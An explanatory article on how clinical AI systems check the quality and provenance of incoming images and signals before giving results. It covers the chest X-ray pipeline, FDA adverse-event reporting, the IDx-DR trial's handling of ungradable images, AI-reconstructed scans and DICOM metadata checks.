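# Input quality and provenance checks in clinical AI, and safe handoff to clinicians

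## What can go wrong with the data a clinical AI system receives?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that analyse medical images, signals and records to help people detect, diagnose or manage disease. Most of them rely on data collected by other equipment and people. Software that reads chest X-rays depends on the hospital's X-ray machines, and software that classifies heart rhythms depends on electrodes that a nurse or the patient has placed on the skin. An *input check* is any test that such a system runs on incoming data before it gives a clinical result. Some checks concern quality, such as whether an image is sharp. Others concern *provenance*, which covers the device and patient the data came from, when it was recorded, and what has happened to it since. When a check fails, the patient still needs care, so the subject also includes the *handoff*, the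 transfer of a case to a clinician along with the relevant information and responsibility.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first two AI-enabled medical devices in 1995, both for cervical cancer screening. By February 2026 it had authorised at least 1,357, double the number it had allowed through 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). People in the field often call devices "certified", which can mean either authorised or compatible. An *authorised device* is one that a regulator allows on the market (cleared, granted or approved in the US, CE-marked in the European Union). A *compatible device* is a camera, scanner or other acquisition device that the AI software's labelling names as a permitted source of input. A hospital can own an authorised X-ray machine that is not a compatible device for the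 AI software it has bought.

### One chest X-ray, from the machine to the clinician

A doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough at a hospital that uses AI software to look for lung disease. The order appears on a worklist in the X-ray room, and the radiographer selects the patient's name before taking the image. If she selects the name above or below it, a good image goes into the wrong person's record. Nobody could detect this from the image alone, though comparing it with earlier films in that record might raise a doubt.

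For a chest X-ray, the patient stands against a flat detector, breathes in and holds still. Movement blurs the edges of ribs and blood vessels. A shallow breath crowds the lower lungs together, which can look like disease, and careless positioning cuts off a corner of the lung. The radiographer also marks which side is left or right, and a wrong marker or a mirrored image makes a collapsed left lung appear to be on the right. Equipment can also introduce faults. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined FDA records for 691 AI-enabled devices, many of them whole scanners with some AI inside. Its list of recalls (a manufacturer's correction or withdrawal of a product) includes devices that could flip or reverse images, and two in which lubricating grease could leave dots or lines on head scans.

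Next the machine converts the detector's readings into a picture. Manufacturers adjust contrast and edges differently, so the same chest can look different on two machines. If the hospital buys a portable unit of a make on which the AI developer never tested the software, nobody knows how well the software performs on its images, even when nothing is broken and nobody has made a mistake.

The machine saves the picture as a DICOM file. DICOM, the standard file format and exchange protocol for medical images, stores *metadata*, the data that describe an image (device model, body part, side, time, settings), in numbered fields called tags. If a tag is blank or wrong, software that selects images by their tags may skip a chest film or analyse a shoulder as a chest. The file then travels through the hospital network to an archive and on to the AI software. Servers along the route may compress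 it, shrink it, convert its grey scale or strip out the patient's details, and any of these steps can change the image or delete a field that the software needs. A transfer can also stop halfway, and someone with network access could alter the file deliberately. Lin and colleagues list recalls of products that failed to transmit data properly, one that could bring up another patient when the user compared scans, and one that included unintended video frames in its calculations.

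The software resizes the image and passes it to a neural network, a long series of calculations whose settings come from training on past images. The network produces a score, often between 0 and 1, for each finding. It can process any grid of numbers of the right size, so a blank frame or a picture of a knee also gets a score for lung disease, and that score may look ordinary. Unless the developers have added an input check, the software cannot return "cannot tell" instead of a score.

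A correct result can still be attached to the wrong examination or reach the clinician after the patient has left. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports about a remote monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Clinicians may also follow an automated recommendation when it is wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*.

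A fault at one of these steps does not necessarily hurt anyone. Sebin and Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, trace the route to harm through five stages: an upstream weakness (in the data, for example), the AI's behaviour, the response of the people who receive its output, the resulting decision about care, and the injury or delay. People or safeguards can intercept the problem at each stage. For example, the radiologist may notice the blur and ask for another film. The route can also vary, since even a technically correct output can do damage if it sends more patients for referral than the clinic can handle.

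### Good enough, correctly labelled, familiar

These faults raise three questions about an input: whether it is good enough to support a result, whether it matches its label, and whether it is the kind of input the developers tested the system on.

Blur, a shallow breath and a missing corner of lung are problems of quality. An image or recording too poor to support a result is called *ungradable*, and how often that happens depends on the patients as well as the equipment. The wrong patient, the wrong side, the blank tag and the altered file are problems of provenance. The portable unit of an untested make is a problem of familiarity. An *unfamiliar input*, technically called *out-of-distribution*, is unlike the data the developers used to train and test the system.

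The questions need different evidence. A program can judge sharpness largely from the image itself, but it needs metadata and other hospital records to check whose chest the image shows. To check whether the image is familiar, it needs a description of the developers' own data for comparison. Passing one check is therefore little evidence that an image will pass the others. A sharp, familiar film is still dangerous if it shows the wrong patient, and a sharp, correctly labelled film of a six-year-old is unfamiliar if the developers tested the software only on adults.

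These problems can overlap. A blurred image is also an unfamiliar one if the training images were all sharp, and when the device-model tag is blank, the program may be unable to determine whether the device is compatible. Developers can combine several input checks into a *trust score*, a single number that they compare with a threshold. This is convenient, but staff cannot tell from a low score alone whether they need to retake a blurred film or resolve a doubt about the patient's identity.

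Some bad inputs would pass on all three questions. Sebin and Sebin give the example of pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, which missed low oxygen more often in Black patients. Oximeters are not AI systems, but an AI system can receive their readings. A reading may have a clean signal and the right label, and come from the same model of oximeter that the developers used. The training data would then probably contain the same error.

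### Wrong results and withheld results

To describe what a bad input does to a system's answers, one needs a few standard measures. For a test that looks for a disease, let TP be the number of true positives (people with the disease whom the test flags), FN the false negatives (people with the disease whom it misses), TN the true negatives and FP the false positives. Then

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

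specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

false negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

If a fraction *p* of the images from people with the disease are poor, overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

overall sensitivity = (1 − *p*) × sensitivity on good images + *p* × sensitivity on poor images

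A hypothetical system has a sensitivity of 90% on good images and 60% on poor ones, and one image in ten is poor. Among 1,000 people with the disease, it misses 90 of the 900 with good images and 40 of the 100 with poor ones. These 130 misses give an overall sensitivity of 87%, only three percentage points below the figure for good images, even though the disease is four times as likely to be missed in patients with poor images as in those with good ones.

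A system can instead withhold its result for all or part of a case, which is called *abstention*. *Deferral* is abstention that passes the decision to a clinician. *Coverage* is the share of cases for which the system gives a result. If the system in the example abstained on every poor image, it would miss 90 of the 900 patients it still answered for, so its sensitivity for those patients would return to 90%. The other 100 patients would depend on the handoff and on the *fallback*, the mode of care that a clinic uses when the automated analysis is unavailable or not trusted. Abstaining would therefore improve the system's figures whether or not those 100 patients did better.

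The importance of the input check also depends on who acts on the result. In an *assistive system*, the software informs a clinician, who decides. The clinician can look at the same film and may notice that it is blurred, though automation bias can make this less likely. In an *autonomous system*, people act on the result without a clinician interpreting the data, so a fault that the input check misses, such as a film of the wrong side, may directly affect the patient's care.

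### What the adverse-event reports contain

The obvious place to look for how often such faults happen in practice is the FDA's public database of device problems, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, along with malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Clinicians and patients may report voluntarily.

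The most useful breakdown covers 266 reports, dating from January 2015 to October 2021, on 25 devices that use machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples). Manufacturers filed 241 of them. Problems with data acquisition account for 218 reports, or 82%. In 203 of those, the device captured no data at all, mostly for mechanical reasons. Scanner arms moved without a command, parts broke or overheated, and machines froze in the middle of a scan. Only 15 reports, under 6% of the 266, describe data that arrived but were faulty, with artefacts, missing portions of the image, or known lesions that barely showed. A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. The 82% figure therefore doesn't show that bad inputs cause four in five failures of clinical AI.

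When a scanner fails to scan, the algorithm receives no data to misread, but people can still be harmed. Of the 43 reports of actual harm, 23 concern extra exposure to X-rays, often because staff had to repeat a scan. This hazard differs from that of software accepting a blurred film. A further 25 reports concern algorithm errors, in which processing the data produced an incorrect or inaccurate result.

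Problems with how devices were used make up only 18 reports, or 7%. Ten of those 18 involved harm (56%), against 33 of the 248 reports about device problems (13%), a relative risk of 4.2 with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 7. The ratio rests on a small number of use problems, and it may exaggerate the danger because manufacturers must report many harmless malfunctions, whereas harmless user errors are easy to forget. In one case, the operator of an ultrasound machine used personal settings instead of the manufacturer's, and signs of a leaking heart valve did not show. The patient later died, though nobody could establish how much the delay mattered. Five other reports concern people who had heart attacks while a consumer heart monitor displayed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects rhythm disturbances but cannot detect heart attacks, so a clean and genuine recording was falsely reassuring.

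Later analyses cover more reports, but the reports are still hard to interpret. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. Fewer than five products account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Two stand out, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, but the researchers caution that their manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) on 36 of their 691 devices, and none on the other 655. The two teams started from different lists of devices and matched them to reports in different ways, so their totals differ. Most devices have no reports, and neither study shows how safe those devices are. They may work well, be rarely used, or fail without anyone recording it.

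It is often unclear whether the AI contributed to a reported event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and classified 108 (25.2%) as potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide. The same uncertainty applies to a navigation system for sinus surgery that Reuters investigated. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the manufacturer added AI, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The present owner says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. Rates cannot be calculated from these counts without the number of operations in each period.

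Input faults can also be recorded in the database under other headings. Babic and colleagues describe a user of the glucose monitor who loaded an expired cartridge of test strips and got a false reading. The database lists this as a device malfunction, although the input was plainly unfit. In another case, software that assesses blood flow to the heart gave a false negative, which the manufacturer later traced to an analyst's mistake. The database lists that event as an injury. The 15 reports of faulty data are therefore a poor guide to the number of input faults, even among reported events.

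### Why silent failures stay out of the database

The blurred chest X-ray might hide a small tumour. The software would then give a low score, the clinician would see no reason to look further, and the patient would go home. This is a *silent failure*, in which a poor input produces a plausible wrong result. If the cancer came to light a year later, people would probably assume it was one of the cases that every test misses, and only someone who reopened the original film would connect the miss with the blur. Clinicians are more likely to discover a false positive, since a follow-up scan will often contradict it, whereas a false negative tends to end the investigation.

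The reporting rules depend on somebody recognising an event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out not to have it. One such case does not prove the device wrong, because the prediction left a 20% chance of no disease. If the device predicts 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is plainly wrong, but no individual report would show it. Similarly, a hospital would find the drop from 90% to 87% in the invented example only by comparing results with confirmed diagnoses across many patients.

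Unfamiliar inputs are even harder to report. One common form is *covariate shift*, a change in the make-up of the incoming data while the disease behaves as before. Babic and colleagues imagine a glucose monitor trained on obese younger men and then used by older, thinner men. Its performance may decline gradually, and MAUDE cannot record the decline because it is not an adverse event. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machines could start the same process on the day of installation.

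Staff may not report problems even when they notice them. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* lists, among the possible barriers, uncertainty about what counts as an adverse event, fear of blame and doubt that the reporting system achieves anything. Clinicians who find an AI tool unhelpful may just ignore it, as Babic and colleagues observe, and never tell the manufacturer.

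The reports that are filed seldom include the details that would reveal an input fault. Of the 943 that Babic and colleagues examined, all lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. None of the most frequent problem codes refers specifically to poor or unfamiliar software input. In a tally for all devices from openFDA, the agency's public data service, last updated on 29 September 2026, the most common code is "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", with 161,618 entries. That code would cover a wrong answer caused by a blurred image, along with wrong answers from any other cause. Researchers also have to identify which reports concern AI devices, which is difficult. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial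 intelligence*, the standard device nomenclature has no AI-specific codes, and automated language analysis of the entries was not accurate enough to replace reading them.

News from 2026 gives little reason to think the records are improving. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study of summary reports, in which manufacturers group events together. The FDA had said it ended the practice in 2019 but continued it through undisclosed exemptions. Of the summary reports, 57% identified no device or use problem, and 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 others. The study covers all kinds of medical devices, so its percentages do not apply directly to AI.

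Recalls provide a partial cross-check on reports, since a manufacturer can find a fault by its own testing. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study that tied 182 recalls to 60 of 950 AI devices, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and compared recalls with two sources of warnings, MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and the researchers found no entry in either source for 22 of them. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, which may have missed some entries, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that reports give reliable early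 warning.

Among the recalled devices, the most common problem Ren and colleagues found was use that departed from the manufacturer's expectations, which affected 12 devices. Devices with such problems had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time), but the 95% credible interval, 0.97 to 10.71, includes the possibility of no difference. The researchers suggest that these problems may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the original ones. That would include unfamiliar inputs, but the codes do not separate them from other kinds of misuse.

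Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly reports on changes in training data and conditions of use, so that a shift in the inputs would be reportable before anyone was hurt. The FDA invited comments until 1 December 2025 on ways to detect and measure changes in the performance of AI devices in use (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

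## How does a system judge whether an image or signal is good enough?

To catch a blurred chest film before the software scores it, developers can write fixed rules, train a second program on images that people have graded, or run the check while the patient is still present so the operator can retake a poor image. A single system can use all three.

### Rules, learned grades and live guidance

With a fixed rule, the system measures one property of the input and compares it with a limit. If software needs 22 pixels for each degree of the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) and a photograph spans 45 degrees, the picture must be about 1,000 pixels across. To check exposure, a program can count the pixels that are almost black or almost white. To check focus, it can measure how abruptly brightness changes between neighboring pixels, because blur smooths these changes. In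 an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, it can look for flat stretches where an electrode lost contact.

Rules like these are quick and need no training data, and when an image or signal fails one, staff get a reason they can act on, such as "too dark". But each rule covers only the property it measures, so a photograph can be sharp, well lit and 1,000 pixels wide and still show the wrong part of the retina.

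To build a learned check, developers ask people to grade a collection of images, then train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to predict the grade. The grades depend on the conventions people choose. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, two specialists scored retinal photographs from 1 (no defects) to 3 (major flaws such as blur). The researchers treated scores of 1 and 2 as gradable, and if the specialists disagreed about whether an image was gradable, they called it ungradable. A classifier trained on such labels would reproduce this cautious convention. Other developers keep a middle category. The quality software in *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* removes low-quality photographs but sends medium-quality ones on for more careful grading.

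A classifier usually produces a probability, so developers have to choose a cut-off. A lenient cut-off lets more poor images through, while a strict one leaves staff to deal with rejected images that they consider readable, as happened with a retinal system in Thai clinics.

Live guidance is especially useful in ultrasound, where the picture depends on how the operator holds and tilts the probe. Caption Guidance, an FDA-authorised program for heart scans, gives turn-by-turn instructions for moving the probe. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Amyloidosis* describes a trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the program. They scanned 240 adults, according to *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators*. The scans were adequate for judging the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of patients,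 and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%.

A newer program, HeartFocus, also scores the view and records automatically when the view is good enough for diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, a novice using the program and an expert each scanned the same 240 patients, and five cardiologists judged the results without knowing who had done each scan. Of the clips that the program recorded automatically, 99.7% were of diagnostic quality, which suggests that cardiologists nearly always agreed when the program accepted a view. By comparison, 93.9% of clips recorded with a "best-effort" setting and 40.5% of those the novices recorded manually were of diagnostic quality. The novices probably recorded manually when the program had not found a good view, so the gap between automatic and manual clips does not measure how much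 the guidance improved their scanning.

Measuring the effect of guidance itself requires a comparison group, and *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment* had one. Thirty operators made 300 scans of the type emergency teams use to look for internal bleeding, half of them with AI guidance. Quality was acceptable in 84% of the guided scans and 68% of the others, and guided scans took about 14 seconds longer. According to the review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, most studies of guided ultrasound measure whether experts find the images adequate. They therefore provide little evidence about whether patients receive more accurate diagnoses.

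### IDx-DR, from the camera to the result

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small blood vessels, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for it in photographs taken at primary care clinics. In April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. No specialist looks at the photographs before the patient gets a result, so the software itself has to detect photographs that are too poor to use.

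The system is indicated for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and one on the macula (the area of sharpest vision). A program on the clinic's computer sends all four to a secure server, where the quality analysis runs first. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes this analysis as a set of independent detectors for retinal area, focus, colour balance and exposure. Within seconds the operator learns whether the set is sufficient and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. The diagnostic algorithm needs four sufficient images, which it searches for signs such as small bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It then combines the findings into one result for the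 patient.

There are three possible outputs:

- "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected": the clinic refers the patient to an eye care professional.
- "More than mild diabetic retinopathy not detected": the patient returns for screening in 12 months.
- "Insufficient image quality": the patient gets no diagnostic result.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), says clinics should immediately retest or refer anyone who gets no result. If the examination is still ungradable after eye drops to widen the pupils, the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another abnormality such as a cataract.

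The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before. They took a four-hour course on how to capture images, improve rejected ones and submit a set, and had to document that they had successfully imaged ten people. The federal rule on retinal software requires manufacturers to supply such training. Later versions of IDx-DR put more of the instruction on the screen. The 2021 version replaced a quick reference guide with prompts for one image at a time (Innolitics, *IDx-DR*, 2021), and the next update added a green tick or a red cross to each photograph (Innolitics, *IDx-DR v2.3*, 2022).

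### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. Partway through, they began seeking out people with high blood sugar to include enough cases of disease. Clinic staff examined each participant with IDx-DR. A certified photographer then took stereoscopic photographs with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a cross-sectional scan of the macula. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the IDx-DR output. The manufacturer funded the study, but an outside firm locked the software and withheld the results from the company until the end.

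In total, 819 people had both a reference grade and an IDx-DR result. The system flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The main reported figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that corrected specificity for the targeted recruitment. Both exceeded the goals agreed in advance, 85% and 82.5%. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes values below the 85% goal, and the trial formally tested only whether sensitivity exceeded 75%.

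An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give several reasons for the drop, including a stricter reference standard. They also point out that novices took the photographs for the software, while experienced photographers took those for the reference. An image that passes the check is good enough to analyse but may still contain less information than an expert's photograph.

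The trial measured coverage as "imageability", the share of people with a usable reference grade who also received a disease result from IDx-DR. Imageability was 96.1% (819 of 852), but this depended on retakes and eye drops. The protocol allowed three attempts, then drops, then three more attempts. About 65% of participants succeeded on the first attempt, 12% on the second or third, and another 20% on the first attempt after the drops. A clinic that could not use drops would therefore have obtained results for only about three-quarters of its patients.

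Some people are much harder to photograph than others. In a separate repeatability study, operators imaged 24 people ten times each. Five of the 240 sets failed the quality check, and all five came from one person, whose other five sets passed. The main trial's accuracy analysis excluded 73 people, 33 because IDx-DR rejected their images and 40 because they had no reference grade. Of these 73, 48% had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the people in the analysis. Black participants made up 47% of those excluded and 28% of those analyzed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but on a simple comparison of these two shares, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

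### Counting the people without a result

How ungradable examinations are counted can change a system's apparent accuracy. In an invented example, a system examines 1,000 people for a disease that 200 of them have. Forty people have ungradable examinations, and 16 of those people have the disease. The system finds 160 of the other 184 people with the disease.

- With the ungradable cases left out, sensitivity = 160 / 184 = 87%.
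- With the ungradable cases counted as missed, sensitivity = 160 / 200 = 80%.
- With every ungradable case referred, sensitivity = (160 + 16) / 200 = 88%.

The software and photographs are the same each time. The 88% figure comes with 24 needless referrals and assumes that all 16 people with the disease see a specialist who finds it. The gap between 87% and 80% is wide because disease is twice as common among people with ungradable photographs (40%) as in the whole group (20%).

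The IDx-DR trial used the first method for its main result. Of the 33 people whose images it rejected, ten (30%) had more than mild retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues call this rate comparable with the rate in the people they analysed, but with a sample of 33, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 17% to 47%. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls from 87.4% to 83.2% (173 of 208). The trial's published worst-case sensitivity, 80.7%, concerns a different group, the 40 people without a reference grade.

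The counts also vary between documents. In places, the FDA's 2018 summary gives 38 rejected people instead of 33. The 2022 summary reanalyses 850 participants from the same trial, with 31 rejected by the original version, and its figures imply that only five of those had the disease. It does, however, report the results with the ungradable people both excluded and included:

| Treatment of ungradable people | Sensitivity, original version | Specificity, original version | Sensitivity, 2022 version | Specificity, 2022 version |
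|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| Counted as errors | 85.2% | 85.9% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| All referred | 87.7% | 85.9% | 88.2% | 85.5% |

The last row combines the summary's best-case sensitivity with its worst-case specificity. The summary's best case also assumes that the system cleared every healthy person who was ungradable, which is impossible for a clinic that refers all ungradable people.

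These differences are small because IDx-DR rejected few people, but they can be much larger with a simpler camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor that uses one photograph per eye from a cheaper handheld device. The successor's sensitivity per eye fell from 79.6% to 64.5% when ungradable diseased eyes were counted as missed. In practice, the system output a referral for patients with insufficient images.

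### Who decides what is good enough?

The manufacturer usually sets the quality standard and can change it. The 2022 update to IDx-DR replaced the quality classifier, and the company ran the old and new versions on photographs from the original trial. Using the first photographs of each person, the new version could give a result for 552 of 850 participants and the old one for 533. Using the final photographs, after retakes and pupil-dilating drops, the new version could give a result for 809 and the old one for 819. The FDA still accepted the two versions as substantially equivalent.

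Products from different companies can also differ on whether the same image is good enough. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* describes 779 patients whose images had passed the IDx-DR check. A rival system, RetCAD, rejected the images of 21 of them. The researchers couldn't test whether RetCAD would accept images that IDx-DR had rejected, because they had none.

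Some studies use no such standard. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* evaluated the DAIRET algorithm with no "ungradable" category for either the software or the human grader. Every photograph therefore got a classification, and any errors caused by poor images are included in the accuracy figures without being identified. By contrast, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* removed poor photographs before calculating its results. It lost only 4 of 1,996, using the same camera model as IDx-DR and no eye drops. A low rejection rate alone does not show whether the patients were easy to photograph, the operators were skilled or the check was lenient.

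Software may need different things from an image than the people who grade it, who tend to ask whether they could read it themselves. *Learning image quality assessment by reinforcing task amenable data selection* (2021) notes that a shadow does no harm if it falls away from the area of interest, while a "good quality" image can have too narrow a field of view for the task. It proposes defining quality as *task amenability*, or how well a particular task can be done with the image. Two programs learn together: one performs the clinical task, and the other, a controller, scores the images and selects which to use. The controller receives a reward when the first program performs well on the selected images, so it learns to favour images that suit that program.

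*Adaptable image quality assessment using meta-reinforcement learning of task amenability* (2021) reports that quality scores from a controller rewarded for good task performance differed significantly from human scores. This method avoids relying on human judgements of quality, which may not match what the task needs, but the controller could learn to reject difficult patients along with bad images.

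ECG software can reject recordings that cardiologists are able to read. Many smartwatches and pocket devices record a 30-second ECG from a single pair of contact points and check it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, recorded 206 hospital patients on four such devices. The manufacturers' software called 14% to 17% of the recordings inconclusive, depending on the device, but cardiologists could interpret 99% of them. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, pooled several studies and found that 3% of recordings were difficult to read manually.

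Weidlich and colleagues found artefacts such as noise or a drifting baseline in only 57 of the 133 inconclusive recordings. Others contained extra beats, slow electrical conduction or the signal of a pacemaker. The manufacturers' programs also give no rhythm diagnosis when the heart beats fewer than 50 times a minute, or faster than an upper limit between 100 and 150 that varies by brand. A patient with a clean recording can therefore get the same "inconclusive" result as one whose finger slipped, although repeating the recording is likely to help only the second. Software from PulseAI, a company whose staff took part in the study, left only 1.2% of the same recordings inconclusive, so most of them contained enough information for an automated reading.

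Weidlich and colleagues counted each inconclusive result as an error, the strict method from the invented example, and found specificities of 77% to 83% for the manufacturers' programs. Iqhrammullah and colleagues reported a pooled specificity of 94% for smartwatch software. Differences in how inconclusive results were counted may explain part of the gap.

Software can also find more disease than people do in images that people find hard to use. In the 2024 trial of the handheld camera, expert readers who saw only the handheld photographs found 67.2% of the diseased eyes, against 79.6% for the AI. But the experts raised far fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 99.8% against 88.4%, so some of the difference may come from their reluctance to call an eye diseased. The AI missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and the experts missed the same 14, mainly because the damage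 lay outside the area the camera covers. A quality check can confirm that a photograph shows the intended area, but not that the area is large enough to include the disease.

### AI-enhanced images

A newer problem for quality checks is that AI may have altered the image before it arrives. Scanners increasingly use neural networks to reconstruct a picture from raw signals, or to remove noise and sharpen detail afterwards. This can shorten a scan or reduce the patient's radiation dose. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the result can look better but contain less accurate information about the patient. All five work at the FDA, though they write that the views are their own.

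A network learns typical anatomy from other people's scans. It can use this to fill gaps in the signal, but it cannot add information about the patient being scanned. If the signal from a small tumour is too weak, the network may replace it with smooth, plausible tissue.

Delfino and colleagues illustrate this with a brain scan to which they added an artificial lesion. They simulated scans run four and eight times faster than normal, which collect less data, and reconstructed each with a conventional method and with AI. Both methods showed the lesion at fourfold speed, but neither did at eightfold speed. At that speed, the conventional image was so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the AI image still looked fit for diagnosis.

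A common numerical measure failed as well. Root mean squared error (RMSE) compares each pixel *x* in an image with the matching pixel *y* in a reference image:

RMSE = √(average of (*x* − *y*)²)

A small lesion occupies few pixels, so losing it barely changes the average error. The eightfold AI image without the lesion had a lower error than the fourfold conventional image that still showed it.

The FDA group describes a study of patients' liver scans by Jensen and colleagues. Three readers gave AI-reconstructed images an average quality score of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for conventional ones, and the AI images also had a better signal-to-noise ratio in the tumours. Yet the readers found 136 of 161 tumours (84.5%) on the AI images and 159 (98.8%) on the conventional ones. The AI images came from scans at a lower radiation dose, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from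 that of the dose. Even so, both the readers' ratings and the signal-to-noise ratio were better for the images on which readers missed more tumours. In a reported case of the opposite error, neural-network reconstruction of a 30-year-old man's hip scan showed cartilage damage that was not there.

Delfino and colleagues focus mainly on human readers, but diagnostic software that receives such images has the same problem. A rule that measures noise or sharpness would pass them, as would a classifier trained on people's opinions of how images look. The software also cannot check whether a tumour is missing from a new patient's scan, because it has no reference image for comparison. Delfino and colleagues consider it essential to know when AI has reconstructed or enhanced an image. An input check can reliably use this information only if the scanner or image-processing software recorded it in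 the metadata.

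## How does a system check which device made the data and whether the record is complete?

Diagnostic software relies on metadata for the make of the machine, the side of the body, the patient's identity and any record of AI enhancement. People and machines can fill in these fields wrongly or leave them empty, so the software has to check them first.

### The metadata check, step by step

Developers can arrange the check in different ways. For X-rays and CT scans, which picture the body in slices, one workable order is:

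1. Test whether the file follows the DICOM standard. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends comparing each tag with the standard's rules on the format of its value, the number of values and whether the tag is compulsory. Pixel Spacing (0028,0030), for example, must contain two numbers, the distances in millimetres between pixels down and across the image.
2. Read Manufacturer (0008,0070), Manufacturer's Model Name (0008,1090) and Software Versions (0018,1020).
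3. Look for that combination in the list of compatible devices.
4. Compare Modality (0008,0060), Body Part Examined (0018,0015), View Position (0018,5101) and the side, in Laterality (0020,0060) or Image Laterality (0020,0062), with what the software can analyse and what the doctor ordered.
5. Check the settings and time, including Slice Thickness (0018,0050), Acquisition Date (0008,0022) and Acquisition Time (0008,0032). A thick CT slice can blur a small lung nodule into the tissue around it, and an old scan may no longer reflect the patient's condition.
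6. Match Patient ID (0010,0020), Patient's Name (0010,0010) and Patient's Birth Date (0010,0030) to the hospital's records. Accession Number (0008,0050) should match the order for the examination.
7. Count the files and look for signs of alteration. Image Type (0008,0008) distinguishes original images from derived ones, and Lossy Image Compression (0028,2110) shows whether compression has discarded detail. If the file carries a digital signature, verify it.

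An ordinary X-ray or CT file can be valid without identifying the machine that made it, because the DICOM standard allows a blank Manufacturer tag and makes the model name optional.

The third step depends on an accurate list of compatible devices. EyeArt, a program from Eyenuk, looks for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. In the 2020 clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA's form lists one compatible camera, the Canon CR-2 Plus AF, but the company's summary also lists the CR-2 AF. A program that compared names exactly would accept or reject the CR-2 AF depending on which document its developers had copied. Two machines may also record the same manufacturer's name differently, so strict matching can reject compatible devices. Looser matching may accept a similar model that nobody has tested.

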